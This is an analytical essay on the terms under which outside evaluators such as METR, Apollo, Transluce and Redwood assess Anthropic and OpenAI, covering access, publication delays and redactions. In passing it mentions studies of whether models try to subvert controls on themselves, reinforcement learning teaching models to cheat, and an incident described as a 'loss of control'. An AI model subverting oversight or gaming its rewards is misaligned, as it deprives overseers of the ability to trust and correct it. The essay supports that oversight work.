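According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing it, and speak directly to employees. An outside tester mostly sees the finished product. Suppose the smoke alarm laboratory had staff working inside the factory. Its test fires would still show that six alarms failed to sound, but it could also read the purchasing records and find that the manufacturer had switched to a cheaper sensor in March. It could then talk to the engineer who had objected to the change, and warn that every alarm made since March may have the same fault.

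That autumn, METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also compared the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how much the company's progress was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described this work as separate from the company's new programme for embedded evaluators. Still, the comparison required inside access, and METR published its criticism while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

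The sponsor gains new means of control in return. An escort keeps visitors away from unrelated secrets, but employees may be less frank with a colleague listening. If the evaluator uses a company laptop, the sponsor can usually see which files the evaluator opens, and may guess the report's findings before it is drafted. A list of approved interviewees reduces the risk of someone revealing a secret by mistake, but it would also let the smoke alarm's manufacturer leave out the engineer who objected to the sensor.

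Sponsors may also limit what evaluators do afterwards, to keep secrets from reaching a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols. Such a period usually keeps a person out of certain jobs for some months, which is reasonable for a researcher who has just read a company's training code. Anthropic and OpenAI also considered barring a whole organisation from working inside a second company. That would do more harm, because the evaluator couldn't compare companies' practices. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any limits they adopted haven't forced it to choose between them. A contract should name the people a limit covers, the work they may not do, and the date it ends.

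### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how a short visit can weaken a report. METR sent two people and Redwood sent one, and OpenAI extended their time on site from two days to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

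The more complete transcripts were the best evidence, but the researchers received them only on the last visit and so had the least time to study them. An evaluator could guard against this with a clause that extends the visit whenever important records arrive late. It could also base the number of days on the sponsor's rough estimate of how many records there are.

The researchers disclosed that they had made edits after OpenAI commented, and that they worried a harsh report might deter companies from inviting evaluators. Mother Jones called the inquiry "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, but the magazine knew about several of the weaknesses because the researchers had admitted them. The haste and the late transcripts probably did more damage than the edits, since authors can refuse to change their tone but can't report evidence they had no time to read.

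From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices it issued them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information.

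Keeping the full report of a security review private and publishing a short one can be sensible, because the details might help someone evade the monitors. But METR and Redwood also couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they had been able to in some earlier evaluations, so readers of the summary couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything or how important it was. Stating the number of passages removed would have revealed no secrets. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future work.

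### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators will see dangerous or commercially sensitive information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

According to Reuters, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The comparison with a particular team is useful because "employee-like" access could otherwise mean a senior researcher's or a salesperson's.

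Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to the evaluation. Withholding privileged information is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic has a good reason to do it, because a company that shares its lawyers' advice with an outsider may lose the right to keep that advice out of court. But lawyers often lead a company's own inquiry after an incident, so METR might be unable to read some of the most candid accounts of what went wrong. METR could ask for the underlying facts in a separate document that contains no legal advice. Withholding the architecture matters little when METR tests how a model behaves, but it could matter if a change in architecture makes the model harder to monitor.

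Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR had far less freedom when OpenAI held the right to approve its reports.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to those of the second. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported the announcement under a headline saying that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators.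 That is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic could still stop a first-tier evaluator's report.

SecureBio is in that tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review. Starting small is a reasonable way to find out whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, which decides on its promotion and can block the review in the meantime. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the criteria for promotion in advance and limiting them to matters such as security and factual accuracy.

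Under a partnership between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so an alarming report could discourage its own customers. Readers of Faculty's reports will therefore need to know how much of Anthropic's investment goes to Accenture and what other business the two companies do together. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

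### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

The agreement with Apollo puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will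 publish two reports, the first on training and the second on the other three claims.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code and data, results from training runs with the available records of the model's reasoning, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo controls its conclusions, but OpenAI may redact evidence for them, and statements by employees need separate confirmation.

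METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, but it can also teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Within this run, METR can sample checkpoints, training records and the output of OpenAI's monitors, and it decides what to look for. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a second review of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

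Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed account of its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit from early December to judge OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

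Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide the devices and workspace. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Any evaluator could ask for the right to publish such a list. The list would reveal none of the sponsor's secrets if it described each request in general terms, and it would make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing.

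Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about the results from internal-only models. If OpenAI's tests missed 4 of 100 deceptive answers from a released model and 30 of 100 from an internal one, the public would learn only about the 4. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI independently of its executives. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee. The committee can therefore act on the unpublished results, but its members are still part of the OpenAI organisation, and outsiders can't see whether they act.

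Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help find and correct unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps repair a model has an interest in finding that the repair worked, so someone else should judge the result.

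The table sets METR's arrangement at Anthropic beside OpenAI's four agreements.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and length | Six METR staff. Anthropic promised ongoing access in September. | Six Apollo staff for four months. Transluce has six weeks. |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed questions for each evaluator. METR's first assessment covers one training run. |
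| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages for all four. OpenAI may withhold other material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. |
| Access to employees | Anthropic described direct conversations as part of embedded evaluation. | Apollo may interview employees whom OpenAI has approved. |
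| Control over publication | No veto over METR. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. | OpenAI may redact confidential information. Transluce may not publish results from internal-only models. |
| Weaker terms for some evaluators | Evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish. | Terms vary by agreement. |

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising employee-like access. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. The November agreements followed this narrower approach. Transluce wrote that its own access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. This is strong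 evidence that OpenAI hasn't yet met the promise, because Transluce had just accepted the terms and hopes to return in 2027, so it had little reason to understate its access.

Critics focused on the limits on evaluators' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where colleagues discuss their work. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". An evaluator who may ask only agreed people about agreed topics will probably have trouble finding a problem that nobody at the company thought to include in those topics.

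Mowshowitz points out that none of the agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also asked to study internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to be cautious about what the company shows outsiders, but it also gives the public more reason to want an independent count of these incidents.

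In its reply, OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards and said it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It added that evaluators may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right about the lack of standards. Anthropic said in September that standards were lacking for what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report it. But that lack doesn't explain why the agreements offer less than OpenAI itself promised, especially since Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. A better defence is that a team with one well-defined question may learn more in four months than a team that looks around the whole company without one. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of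 about eight weeks in early 2027, and a good test of OpenAI's reply will be whether it grants the planned access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

A narrow scope works better for some of Apollo's claims than for others. One clear example would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but confirming it requires much more evidence. Suppose a model made visible attempts on 3 days out of 90, and Apollo could examine the records for 30 of the 90 days. If Apollo picked the days at random, it would have about a 29% chance of missing all three attempts. If OpenAI picked them, nobody could calculate that chance. An evaluator with limited access should therefore insist on drawing its own random sample, even if the sponsor then removes customers' private data from it.

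This problem caused concern before Apollo could publish any findings. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could discuss this publicly because it had negotiated a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator that can't get the access it wants should at least secure that right, so that readers don't take a report that it found no attempts to mean there were none.

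The critics have interests of their own. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and some of the harshest comments came from people OpenAI had fired. But their main complaint, that evaluators get less access than employees, matches Transluce's description of its own terms.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Before OpenAI announced the four agreements, it fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved with the resulting report.

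According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that the three had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The former employees have instead emphasised OpenAI's treatment of evaluators, and said they worried the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

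Both accounts could be true. Someone may break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company may enforce the rule more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised. The former employees' account of the negotiations is more useful as evidence, because the terms OpenAI later signed were indeed limited.

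Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make the remaining employees more guarded. An engineer who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over an outside collaboration has a strong reason to answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. The rules on conversations add to this caution, because an employee who isn't on the approved list can't raise a concern with Apollo privately. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with them.

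METR proposed in October that AI companies allow private interviews with staff. An evaluator could also ask the sponsor to tell employees in writing which subjects they may discuss, and to name someone who will decide unclear cases within a day. The sponsor should promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. It could still discipline an employee who deliberately disclosed anything on a written list of secrets, such as the model's weights or a customer's data.

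## Limiting how long findings can be delayed

An evaluator with good access, its own copy of the evidence and a secure right to publish may still have to wait. A long delay can serve a sponsor almost as well as a veto, because a finding loses much of its value once customers have bought the product or a newer version has replaced it. Boots received the Synthroid results more than six years before doctors could read them. In half of the 42 Danish trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues examined, the sponsor had a right to delay publication.

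### How long each reason can justify

Checking facts takes the least time. The smoke alarm manufacturer's engineers might need a day to examine the two alarms they think the technician wired wrongly, and a few more days to write to the laboratory. Two weeks is enough to check most reports, though a report that draws on months of internal records may need four.

Patent applications can require a longer delay, because in most countries an inventor who publishes an invention before applying for a patent loses the right to one. The University of California's policy therefore gave sponsors 30 days to comment and another 60 if someone was filing an application. Other American universities often agree to similar terms, with a month or two for review and more time for patents. The extra time should cover only the passages that describe an invention, and it should end on the day of filing. A test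 result, such as 6 of 50 alarms staying silent, can't be patented. If an appendix describes a new sensor, the laboratory can publish the result now and the appendix after the application is filed.

Repairing a security flaw may take months, and publishing some details before then could help an attacker. Researchers need to delay only those details and can publish the rest of their findings sooner.

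Hospitals in a large trial may wait longest to publish, because nobody can pool the results until the last site has finished. One year after the last site finishes is a reasonable cut-off, but it limits the delay only if the investigators are then allowed to publish. Vivex's 12-month target for its back-pain trial doesn't give them that right.

A sponsor may have several of these reasons for delay at once, so the contract should make the periods run at the same time. Fourteen days for facts, 60 for a patent and 90 for a security repair take 164 days one after another, but only 90 if they start together.

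### The 90-day deadline for software flaws

People who find security flaws in other companies' software have argued for decades about how long publication should be delayed. Under the older approach, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software's maker (the vendor) decides when the finder may publish, on the theory that publishing before a fix exists puts users at risk. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, worked this way for over a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

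Google Project Zero now sets its own publication dates. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the team's report to give users a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. For example, a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway.

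A vendor can get 14 days beyond the usual 90 if it commits to delivering the fix within that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90, with a possible extension of 3. A vendor that says it won't fix the flaw gets no further delay, because there is no fix to wait for. Google has allowed more time than these rules permit in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws.

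With a fixed publication date, findings are published even if the vendor does nothing. If publication requires the vendor's approval, the vendor can keep a finding secret by not answering an email, which can easily happen when its engineers have other work. A fixed date gives the vendor a reason to reply promptly, point out errors while the text can still change, and fix the fault before customers read about it.

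Project Zero's record fits this account. Of the 1,927 flaws it reported from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day extension. The team disclosed the other 60 without a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, and vendors might have become faster anyway. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

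One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Google Project Zero replies that a typical report covers only one step of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another way in. AI may be weakening that reply. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a call for researchers to stop waiting 90 days, because whoever finds a flaw is probably no longer the only one who knows about it. But if attackers can work that quickly, publishing details before a fix is also more dangerous. Faster attacks are a good reason to give vendors less time for repairs, but a weaker reason to publish full instructions when vendors miss the deadline.

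Anthropic has chosen shorter deadlines for flaws that its AI finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those Anthropic reports from January 2027. Until then, the limit is 90 days.

An evaluator can't simply copy these rules. Project Zero can usually set its own deadline because it has signed nothing with the vendor, but an evaluator under an NDA has to negotiate one. Most evaluation findings also help attackers far less than a technical description of a security flaw does. Ninety days therefore makes more sense as the maximum delay for dangerous details than as the normal wait for a whole report.

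### Starting, extending and ending the delay

The simplest starting point is the day the evaluator delivers its draft. If the period begins only when the sponsor accepts the draft as complete, the sponsor can delay the findings by putting off acceptance. Starting at the end of testing would let an evaluator that writes slowly use up the sponsor's time to comment. A corrected draft shouldn't restart the period, or a sponsor like Boots could keep raising objections for years. If the evaluator adds a new finding, the sponsor can have a fresh period for that finding alone.

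If the sponsor can extend the limit on its own, it can keep delaying the findings. Requiring the evaluator's consent is better, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back will find it hard to refuse. The contract could instead allow one 14-day extension, provided the sponsor gives a written reason that the evaluator may publish.

In harder cases, an outsider could decide how long to delay disclosure. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would set disclosure periods for sensitive AI flaws and help handle requests for more time. It would also pass reports to other companies, since a flaw in one AI model often exists in similar models. An ordinary confidentiality clause would prevent an evaluator from warning those companies, so the contract should permit private warnings during the delay.

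The contract must also specify what happens if the sponsor doesn't reply. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require its written approval but set no time limit for a reply, so under that wording an evaluator that hears nothing can't publish. Anthropic does the opposite when it reports a flaw in software. If the maintainers don't respond within 15 days, it aims to refer the matter to an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline expires.

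An evaluator can ask for a clause like this: "If the sponsor has not replied within 14 days of receiving the draft, the evaluator may publish it, and nothing in the draft remains confidential." Without the last part, an evaluator could have permission to publish and still be sued for revealing a secret. The sponsor will worry about losing a trade secret through one missed email, so the evaluator can send the draft to two named people and remind both of them three days before the period ends.

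An evaluator that is allowed but not required to publish when the period ends can still be pressured privately to wait another month. Its position is stronger if it has announced that it publishes every report on the due date, whoever the sponsor is. Project Zero states its deadline in its first message to every vendor, which leaves little to negotiate. If the two sides still disagree about a few passages, the evaluator can publish the rest on time.

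Readers can check a deadline only if they know about it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero tells the public about a flaw within roughly a week of reporting it. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. An evaluator could post a similar notice when it delivers a draft, along with the draft's hash. The notice wouldn't reveal whether the findings were good or bad, but readers would know when to expect them and could ask questions if nothing appeared. A sponsor with an unreleased product could reasonably ask the evaluator to hold the notice until launch.

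The sponsor should also have to keep quiet during the delay. Otherwise it could describe the evaluation favourably on launch day while the evaluator is still waiting for permission to speak. The contract can end the delay as soon as the sponsor mentions the results in public.

### A delay that lasts almost as long as the product

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing an AI model 7 days before its release and sends the sponsor the draft the same day. The contract allows 30 days for review and a 60-day extension, the same periods as in the University of California's policy, and the sponsor uses all 90 days. The delay ends 83 days after release. If a successor replaces the model on day 90, users will have had the findings for 7 of the 90 days in which the model was current, or about 8%.

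With a 14-day limit and no extension, the report appears on day 7, a week after launch, and users have it for 83 of the 90 days, or about 92%. To publish on release day, the evaluator would have to deliver its draft at least 14 days earlier, so the publication date depends on the testing schedule as well as the review clause.

Few evaluators can finish a report on the last day of testing. The second column of results below allows three weeks for writing.

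| Longest delay | Draft ready when testing ends | Draft ready three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Published on day 83. Users have it for 7 of 90 days (8%). | Published on day 104, two weeks after the successor arrives. |
| 14 days | Published on day 7. Users have it for 83 of 90 days (92%). | Published on day 28. Users have it for 62 of 90 days (69%). |

These percentages probably understate the harm, because many customers decide whether to adopt a model in its first weeks. A late report still has some value, since the successor may share the fault and researchers can learn from the result. But by day 104 the sponsor can answer any criticism by saying that it concerns an old model.

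A 90-day delay matters much less for a finding about a drug that doctors will prescribe for 20 years than for one about a product that will soon be replaced. The parties should therefore compare the longest possible delay with the time they expect the product to stay in use, instead of copying a period from another industry.

### What AI companies have disclosed about delay

When OpenAI announced its four agreements with embedded evaluators in November 2026, it reserved a right to request publication delays. It has not disclosed how long these delays can last. Evaluators and readers also need to know whether an evaluator may refuse a request and whether OpenAI can make a second one. In September, OpenAI had said that outside assessors should allow time to fix problems before publication. Allowing time for a fix is a good reason to withhold details of a security flaw, but a company could describe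 almost any change to a model as a fix.

Apollo sometimes needs OpenAI to attest to a fact before publishing it, which could also delay publication. The passages Mowshowitz quotes set no deadline for OpenAI to attest or request redactions. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest, but a request that OpenAI never answers is harder to report. A contract could treat ten days without an answer as a refusal.

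Anthropic has given METR more freedom over what it publishes, but the public terms are no clearer about timing. Reuters reported the terms in October but mentioned no deadline for Anthropic to request redactions. METR called for timely publication of assessments the day before Anthropic announced the arrangement. Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier need the company's approval to publish, so a deadline matters even more to them.

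The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks that any redaction process be "time-limited" but doesn't propose a limit. It also asks that evaluators be able to communicate with a company's board promptly and without filtering. That would reduce the harm from a delay, because directors could act on a warning while the public report was still under review. It wouldn't help customers choosing a product in the meantime.

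A public report's date doesn't show who caused a delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic didn't publish its own report until August, and METR then needed time for its analysis. An evaluator could make such intervals easier to judge by listing the dates when it received the last important records, delivered its draft, got the sponsor's comments and was free to publish.

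## Redacting a report without losing its findings

Even a report published on time can be of little use if the sponsor has removed the passages that explain its conclusions. Sponsors and researchers can easily agree to redact a secret unrelated to the findings, such as a customer's name in a log, but agreement is much harder when the fact the sponsor most wants to protect is also the best evidence for the report's conclusions.

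In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The argument relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic supported this with an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, it had used to train Opus 4, a number that competitors would also like to see. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the number but recommended that it summarise what it had removed. The public version then said that Anthropic had given METR such an estimate. Readers still couldn't check the number, but they knew that it existed and which part of the argument depended on it.

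### Removing a detail, the evidence or the claim

Suppose the smoke alarm laboratory's report on the six silent alarms has an appendix of temperature readings from the overheated sensors. If the manufacturer removes the name of the sensor's supplier, readers lose a detail but can still check the finding. If it removes the readings, they lose the evidence and have to trust the laboratory's explanation of why the alarms failed. If it removes the sentence about overheating, they lose the finding itself, and customers may assume the six failures were random.

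The same information can be an incidental detail in one report and evidence in another. The supplier's name, for example, would be evidence if the laboratory had concluded that the manufacturer kept buying from a company that had already recalled the sensor. A contract therefore can't protect the findings just by listing the kinds of information the sponsor may remove. Someone also has to check which conclusion each passage supports.

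The evaluator can often replace evidence with a less revealing statement. If a sensor's exact temperature would expose its design, the evaluator could write that the sensor got at least 10 degrees hotter than its rated limit. The evaluator should write the replacement itself, because the sponsor may choose milder wording.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. When Anthropic checked the review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. METR still said in the published version that the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour gives no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Readers can't see what changed, but they know that METR considered it important and that it weakened Anthropic's argument.

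### Which grounds to allow

A contract can limit redactions to a closed list of grounds and require the sponsor to cite one for each passage it removes. The list might include customers' personal data, unrepaired security flaws, instructions that would help someone cause harm, and trade secrets that the sponsor identified in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes METR's October 2026 terms as allowing limited redactions in areas "such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The phrase "such as" may be the reporter's, but in a contract it would leave the list open to other grounds.

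Someone who has read the hidden text also needs to check the sponsor's reasons for each redaction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had said that four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. These errors did little harm, since METR didn't think that publishing any of the five passages would significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. But "commercially sensitive" is too broad to justify a redaction by itself, because almost any bad test result could cost the sponsor sales.

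The contract should also forbid the sponsor from removing a finding because it is unfavourable, as Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI does. That ban is hard to enforce because it concerns the sponsor's motive, and a sponsor can nearly always give another reason. A more practical test is whether the sponsor would remove the same passage if the result had been good. The smoke alarm's manufacturer would publish "0 of 50 alarms failed", so it can't credibly call "6 of 50" a secret. It would want to remove the supplier's name whatever the result, so that redaction passes the test.

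The test won't settle every case. An AI company might hide an unreleased model's excellent score as readily as a poor one, because competitors could learn about its progress from either. In that case, the evaluator could withhold the score but publish what it implies about risk.

Redactions can also be temporary. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year, and a security flaw stops being dangerous once users have installed the fix. The contract could require the sponsor to justify each redaction again after six months and restore any passage that no longer needs protection. This would mean some extra work for the sponsor, but it would keep the secrets that still matter.

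### Telling readers what is missing

For its 2025 review, METR received the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered the general nature of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the status of its internal research. METR agreed with the redactions and said the only ones material to its assessment were the computing estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

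Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers can trust that nobody cut anything from the unmarked pages.

A count of redactions is useful, but it can mislead readers if the evaluator doesn't explain their effect. Deleting fifty names may matter less than deleting one table that contains all the evidence for the report's conclusions. The smoke alarm laboratory could print a statement like this: "The manufacturer removed three passages. Two name suppliers. The third contains the temperature readings that support our explanation of the failures. Readers can check how many alarms failed but not why." Readers would then know which finding they have to take on trust, without learning anything confidential.

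A report with no redactions may still leave out important evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said there were no specific redactions to comment on, but that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR had seen the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and learned that one employee had never directly answered. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "unlikely", which covered everything below 50%.

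METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, so it wrote a second version of its review without that objection. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original. Publishing only the updated version would have given the company credit for clarity that its first report lacked. METR's March review also disclosed objections that it had dropped for private reasons, marking them as "resolved by private correspondence". For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused less often to help with AI safety research, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers don't learn the cause, but they can see that the public report didn't answer the question.

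The evaluator also needs a right to object in public. In its March review, METR wrote that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. The criticism was mild and revealed nothing secret. The right has limits. An evaluator that can't describe the hidden text can't prove its point, and one that hopes to be invited back may keep quiet. The right may help most before publication, when the sponsor has to consider whether a redaction is worth a public complaint. METR's October terms with Anthropic include this right.

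In March and May, METR worked under a much stronger restriction, because Anthropic could veto either review entirely. Anthropic didn't use the veto and redacted nothing from the May review. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

### When most of the evidence has to go

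METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research tested these safeguards much harder. METR had access to scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic improvements, data on computing and staff, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive even for METR. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

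The redactions left the conclusions in place. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic's index of test scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Readers can compare the index with other public tests, but they can't examine most of the evidence about what was causing the speed-up.

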